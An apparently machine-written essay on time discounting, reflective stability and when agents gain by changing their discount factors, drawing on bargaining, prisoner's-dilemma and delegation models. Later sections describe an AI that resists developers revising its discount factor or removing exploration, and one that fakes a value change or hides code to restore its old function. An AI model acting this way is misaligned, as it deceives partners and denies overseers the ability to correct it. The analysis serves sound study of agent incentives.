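The remaining reason is the only one that is a preference against self-modification. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who most wants to marry an extremely charitable person, but dislikes the way such people put strangers before their families. If she could edit her preferences, she could remove the dislike. But she would then no longer mind being neglected by someone she loves, and she might think that this would change too much of herself. An AI system might similarly value staying as it is. In the ticket example, changing its weights would gain the agent 2 units by Monday's standard. If it disliked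 the change by more than that, it would keep its hyperbolic schedule, and would be right to do so by its present standard. It would then be reflectively stable even though it is time-inconsistent.

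## What happens when the rate is uncertain or mixed from several rates

The weights in the earlier sections measured how much an agent cares about utility at different times. But someone who takes $100 today over $110 next year may care about next year just as much and simply doubt that the $110 will arrive. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, uses *time preference* for how a person would trade earlier utility against later utility if she were sure of getting both, and *time discounting* for the trade-off an observer sees, which also reflects the risk of loss. An agent can learn about a risk as time passes, and this affects whether its plans are stable.

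### A risk of unknown size

As Lattimore and Hutter mentioned, a constant, known risk produces exponential weights. In *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, Dimitri and van Eijck give the example of a bank with a 10 per cent chance of default each year. To a depositor who doesn't mind waiting, a promise of 100 euros in five years is worth about 59 euros now, and the bank would have to promise about 169 euros for the promise to be worth 100 euros now.

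Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a recipient who does not know how large the risk is. Suppose an agent has either a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of surviving each period, and thinks the two cases equally likely. It cares equally about all periods, but a reward is worth nothing if it dies first. The weight it gives a reward after a given delay is the average of its chances of surviving that long in the two cases.

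| Delay | Survival in the safer case | Survival in the riskier case | Average | Ratio to the previous period's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.311 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 | 0.898 |

The average falls by 30 per cent in the first period but by only about 10 per cent in the tenth. The risk is constant within each case, but an agent in the riskier case will almost certainly be dead by period 10, so nearly all of the remaining average comes from the safer case.

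With more than two possible risks, the average can be exactly hyperbolic. Let λ be the hazard rate, which is the risk of loss per unit of time, and let f(λ) be the probability density that the agent assigns to each rate. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, the agent discounts hyperbolically if

∫ f(λ)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+kt).

This holds if f(λ) = (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), which makes low hazard rates the most likely and the average rate k. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's explanation assumes no dislike of waiting.

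### Surviving is evidence

Suppose the agent will choose on date 1 between 10 units that day and 14 units on date 2. On date 0 it values the earlier reward at 0.70 × 10 = 7 and the later one at 0.53 × 14 = 7.42, so it plans to wait. If it applied the same discount factors starting from date 1, it would then value the later reward at 0.70 × 14 = 9.8 and take the 10, abandoning its plan as a hyperbolic agent does. But by date 1 the agent has survived a period, which was more likely in the safer case.

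1. On date 0, the chance that the agent was in the safer case and would survive to date 1 was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that it was in the riskier case and would survive was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Once it has survived, the probability of the safer case is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.643.
3. Its chance of surviving to date 2 is now 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5, or about 0.757.
4. It values the later reward at 0.757 × 14 = 10.6, which is more than 10, so it waits as planned.

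The agent's weights are not exponential, yet it has no reason to rewrite itself. Both values have risen by the same factor, 1/0.70, because the agent no longer has to allow for the risk of dying before date 1. In general, let S(t) be the chance, as judged on date 0, of surviving to date t. If the agent also has a time preference with a constant factor δ, its weights are

D(s,t) = δ^(t−s) × S(t)/S(s).

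The parts that depend on s are the same for every payoff date, so these weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. Halevy proves that the result holds whether the risk rises, falls or is unknown, if the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He also proves that when such an agent's time preferences depend only on delay, it is consistent only if those preferences are exponential, so Strotz's result still holds when survival is uncertain.

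If an agent's chance of surviving t periods is 1/(1+t), its chance of surviving t more after it has survived m periods is (1+m)/(1+m+t). Apart from the constant factor 1+m, these are the weights used by Miller and Yampolskiy's successor agent, which discounts hyperbolically from a fixed date. An agent that discounts hyperbolically as a matter of preference has to rewrite itself to get these weights, but one that does so because of its beliefs about risk gets them by updating on its survival, without changing its utility function.

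An agent could also fail to learn, so that on date 1 it still thought the two cases were equally likely and took the 10. On date 0 it would have a reason to prevent this. The remedy would be to correct how it updates its beliefs, because its discount factor doesn't cause the problem.

### Doubtful promises and mortal people

Much of the evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from asking people on a single day about rewards at different delays. Halevy shows that a time-consistent person gives the answers associated with hyperbolic discounting if and only if she believes the risk of loss falls with delay. He illustrates this with promises, some of which are always kept and others never kept.

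Suppose a woman thinks that 30 per cent of promises are worthless, her own discount factor is 0.95 a year, and her utility is proportional to money. Offered $100 now or a promise of $120 in a year, she values the promise at 0.7 × 0.95 × 120, or about $80, and takes the cash. If someone promises her a choice between $100 in ten years and $120 in eleven, both payments carry the same 30 per cent risk, so it cancels out and she prefers the $120, since 0.95 × 120 = 114. When ten years have passed and the $100 is available, she knows this promise was good and still waits for the $120, although she would still see a 30 per cent risk in a new promise from a stranger.

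Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often after the experimenter had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. This suggests that doubt accounts for some of what looks like impatience. People might discount even an experimenter's guaranteed payments because they apply a rule learned from less reliable promises.

Death is a harder case, because the risk of dying rises with age from about 14. Halevy answers that people do not know how frail they are. Each year that a person survives is evidence that she is robust, so her estimate of her own risk can fall even as ageing raises it. But this requires a high initial estimate. With the simplest distribution of frailty in his model, the estimate must exceed the rate at which ageing increases the risk. If ageing raises the risk by about 10 per cent a year, she would have to start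 by expecting a risk of death of about 10 per cent a year. A distribution with more variation in frailty allows a lower starting risk, but the explanation is more convincing for broken promises than for death.

### One decision for two people

The factors 0.9 and 0.5 could also belong to two people. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, imagine identical twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha. Suppose Ada's discount factor is 0.5 and Bertha's is 0.9, and an agent chooses rewards they will share, such as holidays, each giving both twins the same utility. The agent averages the values the twins put on each option. It faces the same choice as before, between 10 units on date 1 and 14 on date 2.

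| | 10 units on date 1 | 14 units on date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, on date 0 | 9 | 11.34 |
| Ada, on date 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Equal average, on date 0 | 7 | 7.42 |
| Bertha, on date 1 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Ada, on date 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Equal average, on date 1 | 10 | 9.8 |

Bertha prefers to wait on both dates and Ada on neither, but their average favors waiting on the earlier date and not on date 1. Between the two dates, the value of the later reward doubles for Ada and rises by only a ninth for Bertha, so Ada's preference against waiting has more effect on the average on date 1. Surviving a period was evidence about the risk, but the agent learns nothing about how much weight each twin should get from the passing of a period.

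A single agent that is unsure which discount rate is right has the same problem, because living through a period gives it no evidence for either rate. Halevy notes that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed an average over constant but unknown discount rates in 2001, and that Omar Azfar had pointed out the inconsistent choices this approach leads to.

### Jackson and Yariv's claim, and the reply

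Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv (2015) argued that collective decisions of this kind must be time-inconsistent if the members discount at different rates and no member is a dictator. They proved that the group's preferences can't be stationary, since stationarity allows only one discount factor. For the twins, the average weight falls by 30 per cent over the first period and about 24 per cent over the second.

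Millner and Heal accept the proof but not the conclusion. Jackson and Yariv also assumed that the group ranks future options the same way at every date, which is time invariance. Without that assumption, a group can be consistent without being stationary. Millner and Heal prove that it is consistent exactly when the weight of each member i on date τ is proportional to

w(i) × δ(i)^τ,

where w(i) is the member's weight on date 0 and δ(i) is her discount factor. For the twins, equal weights on date 0 become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Bertha and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Ada on date 1, or shares of 0.643 and 0.357. The later reward is then worth 0.643 × 12.6 + 0.357 × 7 = 10.6, and the plan stands. The arithmetic is the same as for the agent that had survived a period, with Bertha's share in place of the probability of the safer case.

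Carrying the weights forward this way gives the patient twin more and more influence. Bertha's share is 76 per cent on date 2, 95 per cent on date 5 and 99.7 per cent on date 10. Millner and Heal show that this still amounts to giving each twin's lifetime utility, discounted to date 0, the same weight throughout. Ada's views about date 10 count for little because, on date 0, she cared very little about it.

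An agent that resets the weights to equality on each date is not reflectively stable. On date 0 it expects its successor to choose an outcome worth 7 instead of 7.42, so it would prefer a successor that carries the weights forward. Resetting can also leave both twins worse off by their own standards on date 0. Suppose the agent must also choose on date 0 between 6.5 units immediately and 9.5 on date 1. With equal weights it values these at 6.5 and 6.65, so it waits for the 9.5. On date 1 it resets the weights and takes the 10 instead of waiting for the 14. The table compares this with two other pairs of choices.

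| First reward | Second reward | Bertha's total on date 0 | Ada's total on date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 on date 1 | 10 on date 1 (weights reset) | 17.55 | 9.75 |
| 6.5 on date 0 | 14 on date 2 | 17.84 | 10.00 |
| 9.5 on date 1 | 14 on date 2 (weights carried forward) | 19.89 | 8.25 |

Both twins would prefer the second row to the first. Carrying the weights forward never produces an outcome that every member would have traded for another on date 0. But it can leave one member with less than resetting the weights would, as happens to Ada here.

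### Whether a group should reset its weights

A person with a constant discount factor is both time-consistent and time-invariant, but a group whose members have different factors must give up one of these properties. Millner and Heal conclude that deciding which property the group should keep requires a value judgement, because the answer can't be inferred from the members' own choices.

In Millner and Heal's version of the story, the twins inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday and a planner divides it equally. Suppose each receives $100,000, and every year Ada spends half of what she has left while Bertha spends a tenth. After ten years, Ada has about $98 and Bertha about $34,900. A planner who carries the original weights forward doesn't redistribute the money. A time-invariant planner gives the twins equal claims on what remains at seventy, and so moves about $17,400 from Bertha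 to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

Millner and Heal think time invariance is more realistic when different people decide at each date. Their example is a nation that discovers a large oil deposit and must decide in each period how much to extract. Its citizens differ widely in how much they care about later generations. Each generation is likely to weigh the views of those alive at the time, and has no particular reason to keep the weights its grandparents used. Millner and Heal predict that nations will behave this way, but do not claim that they should.

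The experimental evidence for inconsistent groups is weaker than it first appears. In a 2014 experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked subjects to choose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. One choice was between 105 units immediately and 160 a period later, and another delayed both payoffs by one period. Almost all subjects violated stationarity. But they chose only once between each pair of payoffs, so the experiment could not show whether they would have kept to a plan. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014). A single discount factor with fixed weights did not fit its data, but weights that shift over time in the way consistency requires often did.

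### Changes of mind that the agent would not prevent

An agent may also change its mind because it sees near events more clearly than distant ones. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that is perfectly patient, with δ = 1, but has to estimate how good each future reward will be. It imagines the reward, which gives it an unbiased but noisy signal, and combines this with what it knows about rewards of that kind. The noisier the signal, the more closely its estimate stays to the average for that kind of reward. If the average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent's estimate is on average the true value multiplied by

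D(t) = 1/(1+αt),

where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the true values. An observer who knew the true values would take the agent for a hyperbolic discounter.

With α = 1, the agent's estimates on average equal the values the hyperbolic agent put on 16 units on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. So on Monday it will usually favour waiting, but on Tuesday it will more often take the 16.

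The hyperbolic agent would have given something up to prevent this, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent would not. On Monday it cannot predict which way its estimates will move, and it expects to judge better on Tuesday, when it will have more accurate information. In this example it would have done better to bind itself, because the 30 is worth more, but only someone who already knew the true values could have told it that. It also has no reason to change its discount factor, although it could gain from better foresight.

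Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who spots a pothole in the distance. She would lose 2 units of utility by swerving and 4 by hitting it. Most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and she can't see this one well, so she estimates a loss of about 1.3 and doesn't swerve. She hits the pothole because she underestimated the damage, which is no evidence that she cared less about her later self.

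Unlike true discounting, the model also predicts that a below-average reward will look better from a distance, because the agent's estimate moves towards the average. If rewards of some kind are worth 1 unit on average and α = 0.1, the agent values a reward worth 0.5 at 0.75 from ten periods away. Gabaix and Laibson also cite evidence that patience depends on how well the chooser understands the choice. In a study by Blanchard and Hayden (2015), monkeys discounted rewards by about 10 per cent a second in an abstract task on a computer screen, but discounted very little when the task resembled foraging.

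New information can produce reversals that nearly always go in the same direction. In a well-known experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half of the participants chose a healthy snack over an unhealthy one a week in advance, but only about 20 per cent did when they could choose again at the time. Many researchers have read this as evidence of time inconsistency, but Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* that a consistent person could make the same kind of switch. Suppose that on 80 per cent of days she will prefer the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and on the other 20 per cent she will feel overfull and prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so she will choose it, but on the day she will switch to the unhealthy one four times out of five.

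She would not want to bind herself to the healthy snack, since choosing on the day is better by 0.8 units on average. Strack and Taubinsky prove that, under common assumptions about preferences, complete data on how people rank the options before and after such news can rule out consistency only if the ranking of some pair of options reverses every time. A person's choice to bind herself is evidence of inconsistency, but it is too coarse to measure how inconsistent she is.

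## When other agents make a different rate worth having

The argument for keeping a constant rate left out the possibility that someone pays the agent to adopt another one. Few agents will receive an explicit offer, but if others can see how patient an agent is, they may treat it better or worse because of it, which can have the same effect as a payment.

### Omohundro's exceptions

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the claim that AI systems will preserve their utility functions. All three exist because an AI system stores its utility function physically, and the stored function can have effects of its own.

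In the first case, the utility function refers to itself. Omohundro's example is a system whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, so it does best by setting that function to zero. In the second, the function takes up so much memory that the system gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns conflict. A system might add a term to its utility function that rewards revenge even when revenge harms the system, and show this to a potential attacker, who might then leave it alone.

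The first two have little to do with discounting. A discount factor takes up almost no memory, and few designers would build an agent that wants its factor to be a particular number. The third could apply to any preference that affects how others behave, including patience.

Omohundro later called these situations "rare and artificial". Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) disagree in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They believe an AI system would benefit from changing its utility function in a vast number of situations, mostly because of how other agents would respond.

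Sometimes an agent does better by changing its utility function than by keeping it and behaving as a different one would require. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot anyone who does not adopt the values he demands. The victim can survive only by adopting them, and acting as if it had those values would not be enough. The proof that a different successor brings no gain does not cover this case, because it assumed that an unchanged agent could carry out any plan that a changed one could.

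### Bargaining against a patient opponent

An agent's patience affects how others behave even when none of them is malicious. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. If the other person accepts a proposal, they divide the pie at once. Otherwise, a period passes and the other person makes the next proposal. Suppose Clara proposes first, Clara and David have discount factors δ₁ and δ₂, and each one's utility is proportional to the share received.

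1. Let x be Clara's share when she proposes, and y David's share when he proposes.
2. If David refuses Clara's proposal, he can get y next period, which is worth δ₂y to him now. He accepts anything at least as good, so Clara offers him δ₂y and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y.
3. The same reasoning about David's proposals gives y = 1 − δ₁x.
4. Substituting this into the equation for x gives x = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂x, so x = (1−δ₂)/(1−δ₁δ₂).

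These steps assume that Clara gets the same share whenever she proposes. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, drops this assumption and considers the largest and smallest shares a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both equal the formula, so only one division is possible, and the two players agree on it immediately.

If both have a discount factor of 0.9, Clara gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526 of the pie. If she visibly changes her factor to 0.99 before making her proposal, her share rises to 0.1/0.109, or about 0.917. David accepts the remaining 0.083 because he would do no better by refusing. If he refused, he would have to offer Clara 0.99 × 0.917 = 0.908 in the next period, leaving himself 0.092, which is worth 0.083 to him now.

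Clara receives her share at once, so she does not discount it. Her old self, with δ = 0.9, also values it at 0.917 and approves of the change.

She couldn't get this share by keeping δ = 0.9 and threatening to hold out. Suppose David refused her proposal and then offered her 0.85. Even if she expected to get 0.917 by waiting another period, that would be worth only 0.826 to her, so she would take the 0.85. With δ = 0.99, waiting would be worth 0.908, and she would refuse.

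David can change his factor too. In the table, Clara's share comes first.

| | David keeps 0.9 | David changes to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara keeps 0.9 | 0.526, 0.474 | 0.092, 0.908 |
| Clara changes to 0.99 | 0.917, 0.083 | 0.503, 0.497 |

Clara and David each get a larger share by changing their discount factor, whatever the other does. If both change, they divide the pie almost as they would have at the start, but each now has a discount factor that neither wanted for its own sake. Clara could then raise her share to 0.910 by moving alone to a discount factor of 0.999, and David would have a reason to follow. Miller and colleagues speculate that AI systems under intense competition might end up with nearly the same utility function. In this game, both discount factors would approach 1.

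There is some evidence that patience helps people bargain. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) had pairs of participants bargain over money in a single session. In the main version, each round of disagreement delayed one participant's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both knew this. Those facing the shorter delay did better, as the theory predicts, but about half of all opening proposals were equal splits. People may therefore not use the advantage of patience to push for anything near a 0.917 share.

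When Kim and colleagues postponed every payment by a further week, the advantage largely disappeared, although an extra week should make no difference to someone with a constant rate. The researchers also measured some participants' patience after the bargaining and found few statistically significant links to how they had bargained. Bargainers can respond only to what they believe about each other's patience, and in this experiment they knew the payment delays but could not see each other's preferences.

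### Cooperation that requires patience

Clara's gain in the bargaining game is David's loss, but in other games both sides can gain if both become more patient. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

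If the rounds continue forever, each agent can threaten to defect permanently once the other has defected. Cooperating in every round is worth 3/(1−δ). Defecting now brings 5 units and 1 unit in each later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

| Discount factor | Cooperating in every round | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.67 |
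| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.50 |

A harsher threat would not help agents with a lower factor, because an agent can always secure 1 unit per round by defecting.

Two agents with δ = 0.4 therefore can't sustain cooperation in every round, even though each values it at 5 and permanent mutual defection at 1.67. If both changed their factors to 0.6, they could cooperate, and each would gain 3.33, measured with its original factor. Neither gains by changing alone, because the other agent, still at 0.4, would defect against a cooperative partner. The agent that changed would foresee this and defect too, so it would be left with the old 1.67 and a discount factor that distorts its other choices.

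The threshold of 0.5 applies only to cooperation in every round. The agents could instead take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates, so that each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. The agent whose turn it is to get 0 gets 5δ/(1−δ²) in total by continuing and 1/(1−δ) by defecting forever, so the arrangement is stable when δ is at least 0.25. At δ = 0.4, it is worth 5.95 to the agent that gets 5 first and 2.38 to the other. If taking turns were the alternative, the first agent would refuse a joint change to 0.6. If a fair coin decided which agent got 5 first, each would expect about 4.17 from taking turns, and both would again prefer the change.

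More patience also makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kim and colleagues mention that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has more than one equilibrium. At any discount factor, an agent that expects its partner to defect in every round does best to defect too. To cooperate, the two agents need to agree on how they will play as well as on their discount factors.

In some situations, an agent benefits from being impatient instead. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an AI system that makes itself averse to giving in to blackmail and lets potential blackmailers see this. A lower discount factor could also deter blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can inflict a loss of 100 units that takes effect ten periods after the agent refuses to pay. With δ = 0.9, the agent would pay up to about 34.9 units to avoid the loss. With δ = 0.5, it would pay no more than 0.1, so the blackmailer would have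 little reason to threaten the agent.

### Visibility, trust and the cost of other choices

Changing the rate helps only if others can see the change. If David still believes that Clara's discount factor is 0.9, he will turn down her offer of 0.083, because he expects to get 0.526 by refusing. Miller and colleagues suggest that AI systems could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their utility functions.

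Other agents can also infer how patient an agent is from its choices, but it may be able to fake patience at little loss. In the earlier choice between 10 units now and 12 in three periods, an agent with δ = 0.9 can pass for a more patient one by waiting, which loses it only 1.25 units. If the pie is worth 10 units, the agent would gain about 3.9 by convincing David that its discount factor is 0.99, so David should not treat one such choice as proof.

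Agents that can prove how patient they are may also find it hard to keep that information private. The most patient agents reveal their discount factors to get better terms. Others then assume that anyone who stays silent is less patient, so the most patient of the remaining agents reveal theirs too, and so on, until any agent that stays silent is assumed to be impatient. Miller and colleagues discuss this process, called *unravelling*, for private information in general.

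Even a visible change is not enough if the agent can secretly undo it. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI system would do better if it only appeared to change. In the repeated dilemma, an agent with δ = 0.4 that deceives its partner gets 5.67 by defecting, instead of 5 by cooperating. It could also make a real change but hide a virus near its code that later restores the old function. Partners who suspect this will trust the change less. The changed agent would also not want to revert, so it would have to spend resources looking for anything its past self had left behind.

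How long the change must last depends on the game. Clara needs David to expect patience only until they agree, so she could openly arrange for her factor to return to 0.9 at that moment. Her successor, with δ = 0.99, would regard the return as a loss, so Clara would have to make it impossible to cancel. In the repeated dilemma, a known return date would undermine cooperation from the start. If both agents will defect in every round after that date, neither can be punished for defecting in the last round before it, so both will defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

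While the change lasts, the successor's other choices may be worse by the old standard. Suppose again that the pie is worth 10 units, so that Clara gains about 3.9 by changing, and that her new factor is permanent. In each later period, her successor faces the same choice between 10 and 12 units and waits for the 12. Judged by Clara's old factor, each wait loses 1.25 units, which she discounts to the day of the change. Over the next four periods, the discounted losses add up to 3.88, so the change is still barely worthwhile. Over five, they add up to 4.6, and she should keep her old factor.

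The successor may also accept further changes that the original agent would have refused. Miller and colleagues imagine a system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, each changes its values to give equal weight to both. A powerful third system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because by their new standard the additional thumbtacks make up for the lost paperclips. The first system accepted both changes voluntarily, and it now wants a world without paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that was worse by its original standard. An agent that raises its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 could take the same precaution.

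### Commitments and hired delegates

Clara wouldn't have to become more patient to get 0.917 if she could irrevocably bind herself to refuse any smaller share. David would then have to accept 0.083 or get nothing, and she could keep δ = 0.9 for everything else. She could even bind herself to demand 0.99.

Such commitments are riskier than patience if both sides can make them. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents that will split $100 if they can agree how. An agent that would find anything under $80 unbearable will probably get its $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. Two patient agents still reach an agreement, at 0.503. The ability to commit may also favour the other side. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the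 number of possible rounds grows and the cost shrinks towards zero, the first proposer's share approaches δ/(1+δ). With δ = 0.9, Clara would get 0.474 instead of 0.526.

In the repeated dilemma, a contract can replace patience. At δ = 0.4, an agent gains 0.67 by being the first to defect, so if both agents agree that the first to defect must forfeit 1 unit, neither will defect. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters study contracts that depend on one another. If the contracts agree, they commit the players to a cooperative action. Otherwise they are void. Celik and Peters trace the idea to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz about games between computer programs whose actions can depend on each other's code. For example, each program could cooperate only if the other is an exact copy of it. Neither player would then gain by switching to a program that defects,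 even in a single round, where patience makes no difference.

Clara could also hire someone to bargain for her. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* links Thomas Schelling's 1960 work to the idea of delegation as a commitment. Suppose Clara's delegate has a discount factor of 0.99 and receives 5 per cent of whatever he gets for her. If David knows this, the delegate gets 0.917 of the pie and Clara keeps about 0.872, far more than 0.526.

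The delegate needn't be patient if Clara pays him the right way. Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the best contract gives the delegate a small share of any agreement and a high reward if he fails to reach one. If the pie is worth 10 units, Clara might offer him 5 per cent of what he obtains, or 0.4 units if the talks fail. He would then have no reason to accept less than 8 units, since 5 per cent of 8 is 0.4.

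Delegates can also bring about cooperation. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which each player sends a delegate whose contract everyone knows. It shows that, with suitable contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome (one where no player can do better without another doing worse) can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is such an outcome, so the players can reach it without changing their own preferences.

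Using a delegate has many of the same requirements as changing the discount factor. If David can't see the contract, it will have little effect on his offers. He must also believe that Clara won't overrule her delegate. If David refuses the first proposal, Clara, who still has δ = 0.9, may want to change the contract and settle for less. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* examines a seller whose delegate can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his contract. Renegotiation takes time, so the original contract still has some effect, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. A human delegate also has his own interests, and a contract that makes him a tough bargainer may not motivate him to work hard.

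An AI system could avoid the last problem by writing its own delegate, such as a copy of itself with δ = 0.99 and authority over only this negotiation. If the agent instead changes its own discount factor, its successor is in effect a delegate with authority over everything the agent will ever do, including choices where patience brings no benefit. If David would believe that either one is patient, the agent does better with the limited copy, because it gets the same 0.917 without the later losses.

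An agent can still benefit from changing its own discount factor if nobody will enforce a contract, or if others expect it to overrule any delegate who is more or less patient than it is. Changing the factor may also be easier than using delegates when the agent will bargain with too many others, in circumstances it can't foresee, to arrange a delegate for each occasion.

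## How an artificial agent keeps time and judges changes to itself

Clara could judge a change to her discount factor because she foresaw how her successor would bargain and valued the result by her original standard. An artificial agent will do both only if its designers build it to. The designers must also decide what a period is, since a program can measure time in days or in its own steps.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

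Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that calculate the value of a rewrite differently:

- The *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have by then.
- The *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even after a rewrite.
- The *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but predicts what the rewritten agent would actually do.

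Their definitions use a fixed discount factor, but we can extend them by letting the hedonistic agent use its successor's factor. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 can change its factor to 0.99 before choosing between 10 units now and 12 in three periods.

| Agent | Value of keeping 0.9 | Value of changing to 0.99 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 11.64 | change |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | indifferent |
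| Realistic | 10 | 8.75 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1. Its total is then 1/(1−δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99, so if it could also change its discount factor, it would push it ever closer to 1. If it expected only losses and could not change how it scored them, it would instead lower its discount factor to 0 and stop caring about the future. A loss of 1 unit in every period totals −10 at δ = 0.9 but only −1 at δ = 0.

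The ignorant agent expects to take the 10 however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to rewriting its discount factor. If someone offered it 0.01 units for the change, it would accept, and its successor would then wait for the 12. By its original standard, it would lose 1.25 units to gain 0.01. Everitt and colleagues think designers will typically produce an ignorant agent if they assume that its actions can affect only the outside world. They also note that Hibbard's proof covers such an agent, because the agent never expects the strict gain that Hibbard required for a rewrite.

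Only the realistic agent keeps its discount factor because it understands what a change would do. Besides making the agent resist correction, this has other drawbacks for its designers. If they want its utility function to change as it learns about their wishes, it will prefer a successor that stops learning. If they make it explore by trying random actions, it may remove that feature too, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

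The same problem arises if developers start an agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.5 and plan to raise it to 0.9 after testing. Offered 10 units now or 12 next period, the original agent would value the later payoff at 6 and take the 10, while the revised agent would value it at 10.8 and wait. By the original agent's standard, waiting would lose 4 units each time this choice came up, so it has a reason to prevent the revision.

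Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, so a program that updates its estimates with experience follows a single policy throughout. Designers could therefore write a policy under which an agent acts more patiently every day without modifying itself. But the guarantee covers only agents whose initial policy is optimal by their initial utility function, and this policy would not be.

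### Steps and days

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts and the environment responds at each step, and the discount factor applies once per step. The model does not specify how long a step lasts.

Suppose an agent takes one step a day and discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per day. Faster hardware then lets it take ten steps a day. To keep the same preferences, it must store a factor of 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.9895, per step. If it left the stored factor at 0.9, its daily factor would fall to 0.9^10, or about 0.349. Before the upgrade, the agent would choose 12 units tomorrow over 10 today, because it would value the later payoff at 10.8. After the upgrade, with the stored factor unchanged, it would value that payoff at about 4.2 and take the 10.

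The realistic agent therefore has a reason to change its stored discount factor when its speed changes. An inspector who compared only the stored factors would flag the agent that changed its factor and kept its preferences, and would approve the one that left its factor alone and became much less patient. If a step lasts h days and the daily factor is δ, the factor per step should be δ^h. An agent whose steps vary in length has to measure how long each step lasts.

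An agent could instead discount by its own steps, however long they last. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it values 100 units that arrive after 300 steps at about 4.9. But if it can sleep through the wait and wake one step later, it values them at 99. It would therefore turn down 10 units now and wait for the 100 only if it can sleep.

An agent that discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step never changes that rate, and its later selves agree with its earlier plans, because each step forward rescales the value of all future rewards by the same factor. However, how much it discounts a calendar month depends on how many steps it takes in that month. If it normally takes 300 steps a month, it discounts a month by about 95 per cent when running, but by only 1 per cent when it is paused and the whole month counts as one step.

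An agent that discounts by the step, unlike one that discounts by the day, can also gain by its own standard from changing how fast it runs. Suppose it discounts by 1% per step and expects to lose 100 units tomorrow. The loss counts as about 90.4 units today if the agent runs at ten steps a day, but only 4.9 if it runs at 300. The agent therefore has a reason to speed up before a loss and slow down before a gain, even if this doesn't change the loss or gain itself.

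If the agent cannot choose its speed but knows in advance how fast it will run each day, its discount weights are in effect fixed by date. The agent will then keep to its plans even if the weights fall by 1 per cent on a slow day and by 95 per cent on a fast one.

### Reading a clock

An agent that discounts by the day needs a way to tell how much time has passed. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?* suggests that designers could either find an internal process of the AI system that correlates with real time or add a device that measures time from a physical process the system can't alter, such as radioactive decay.

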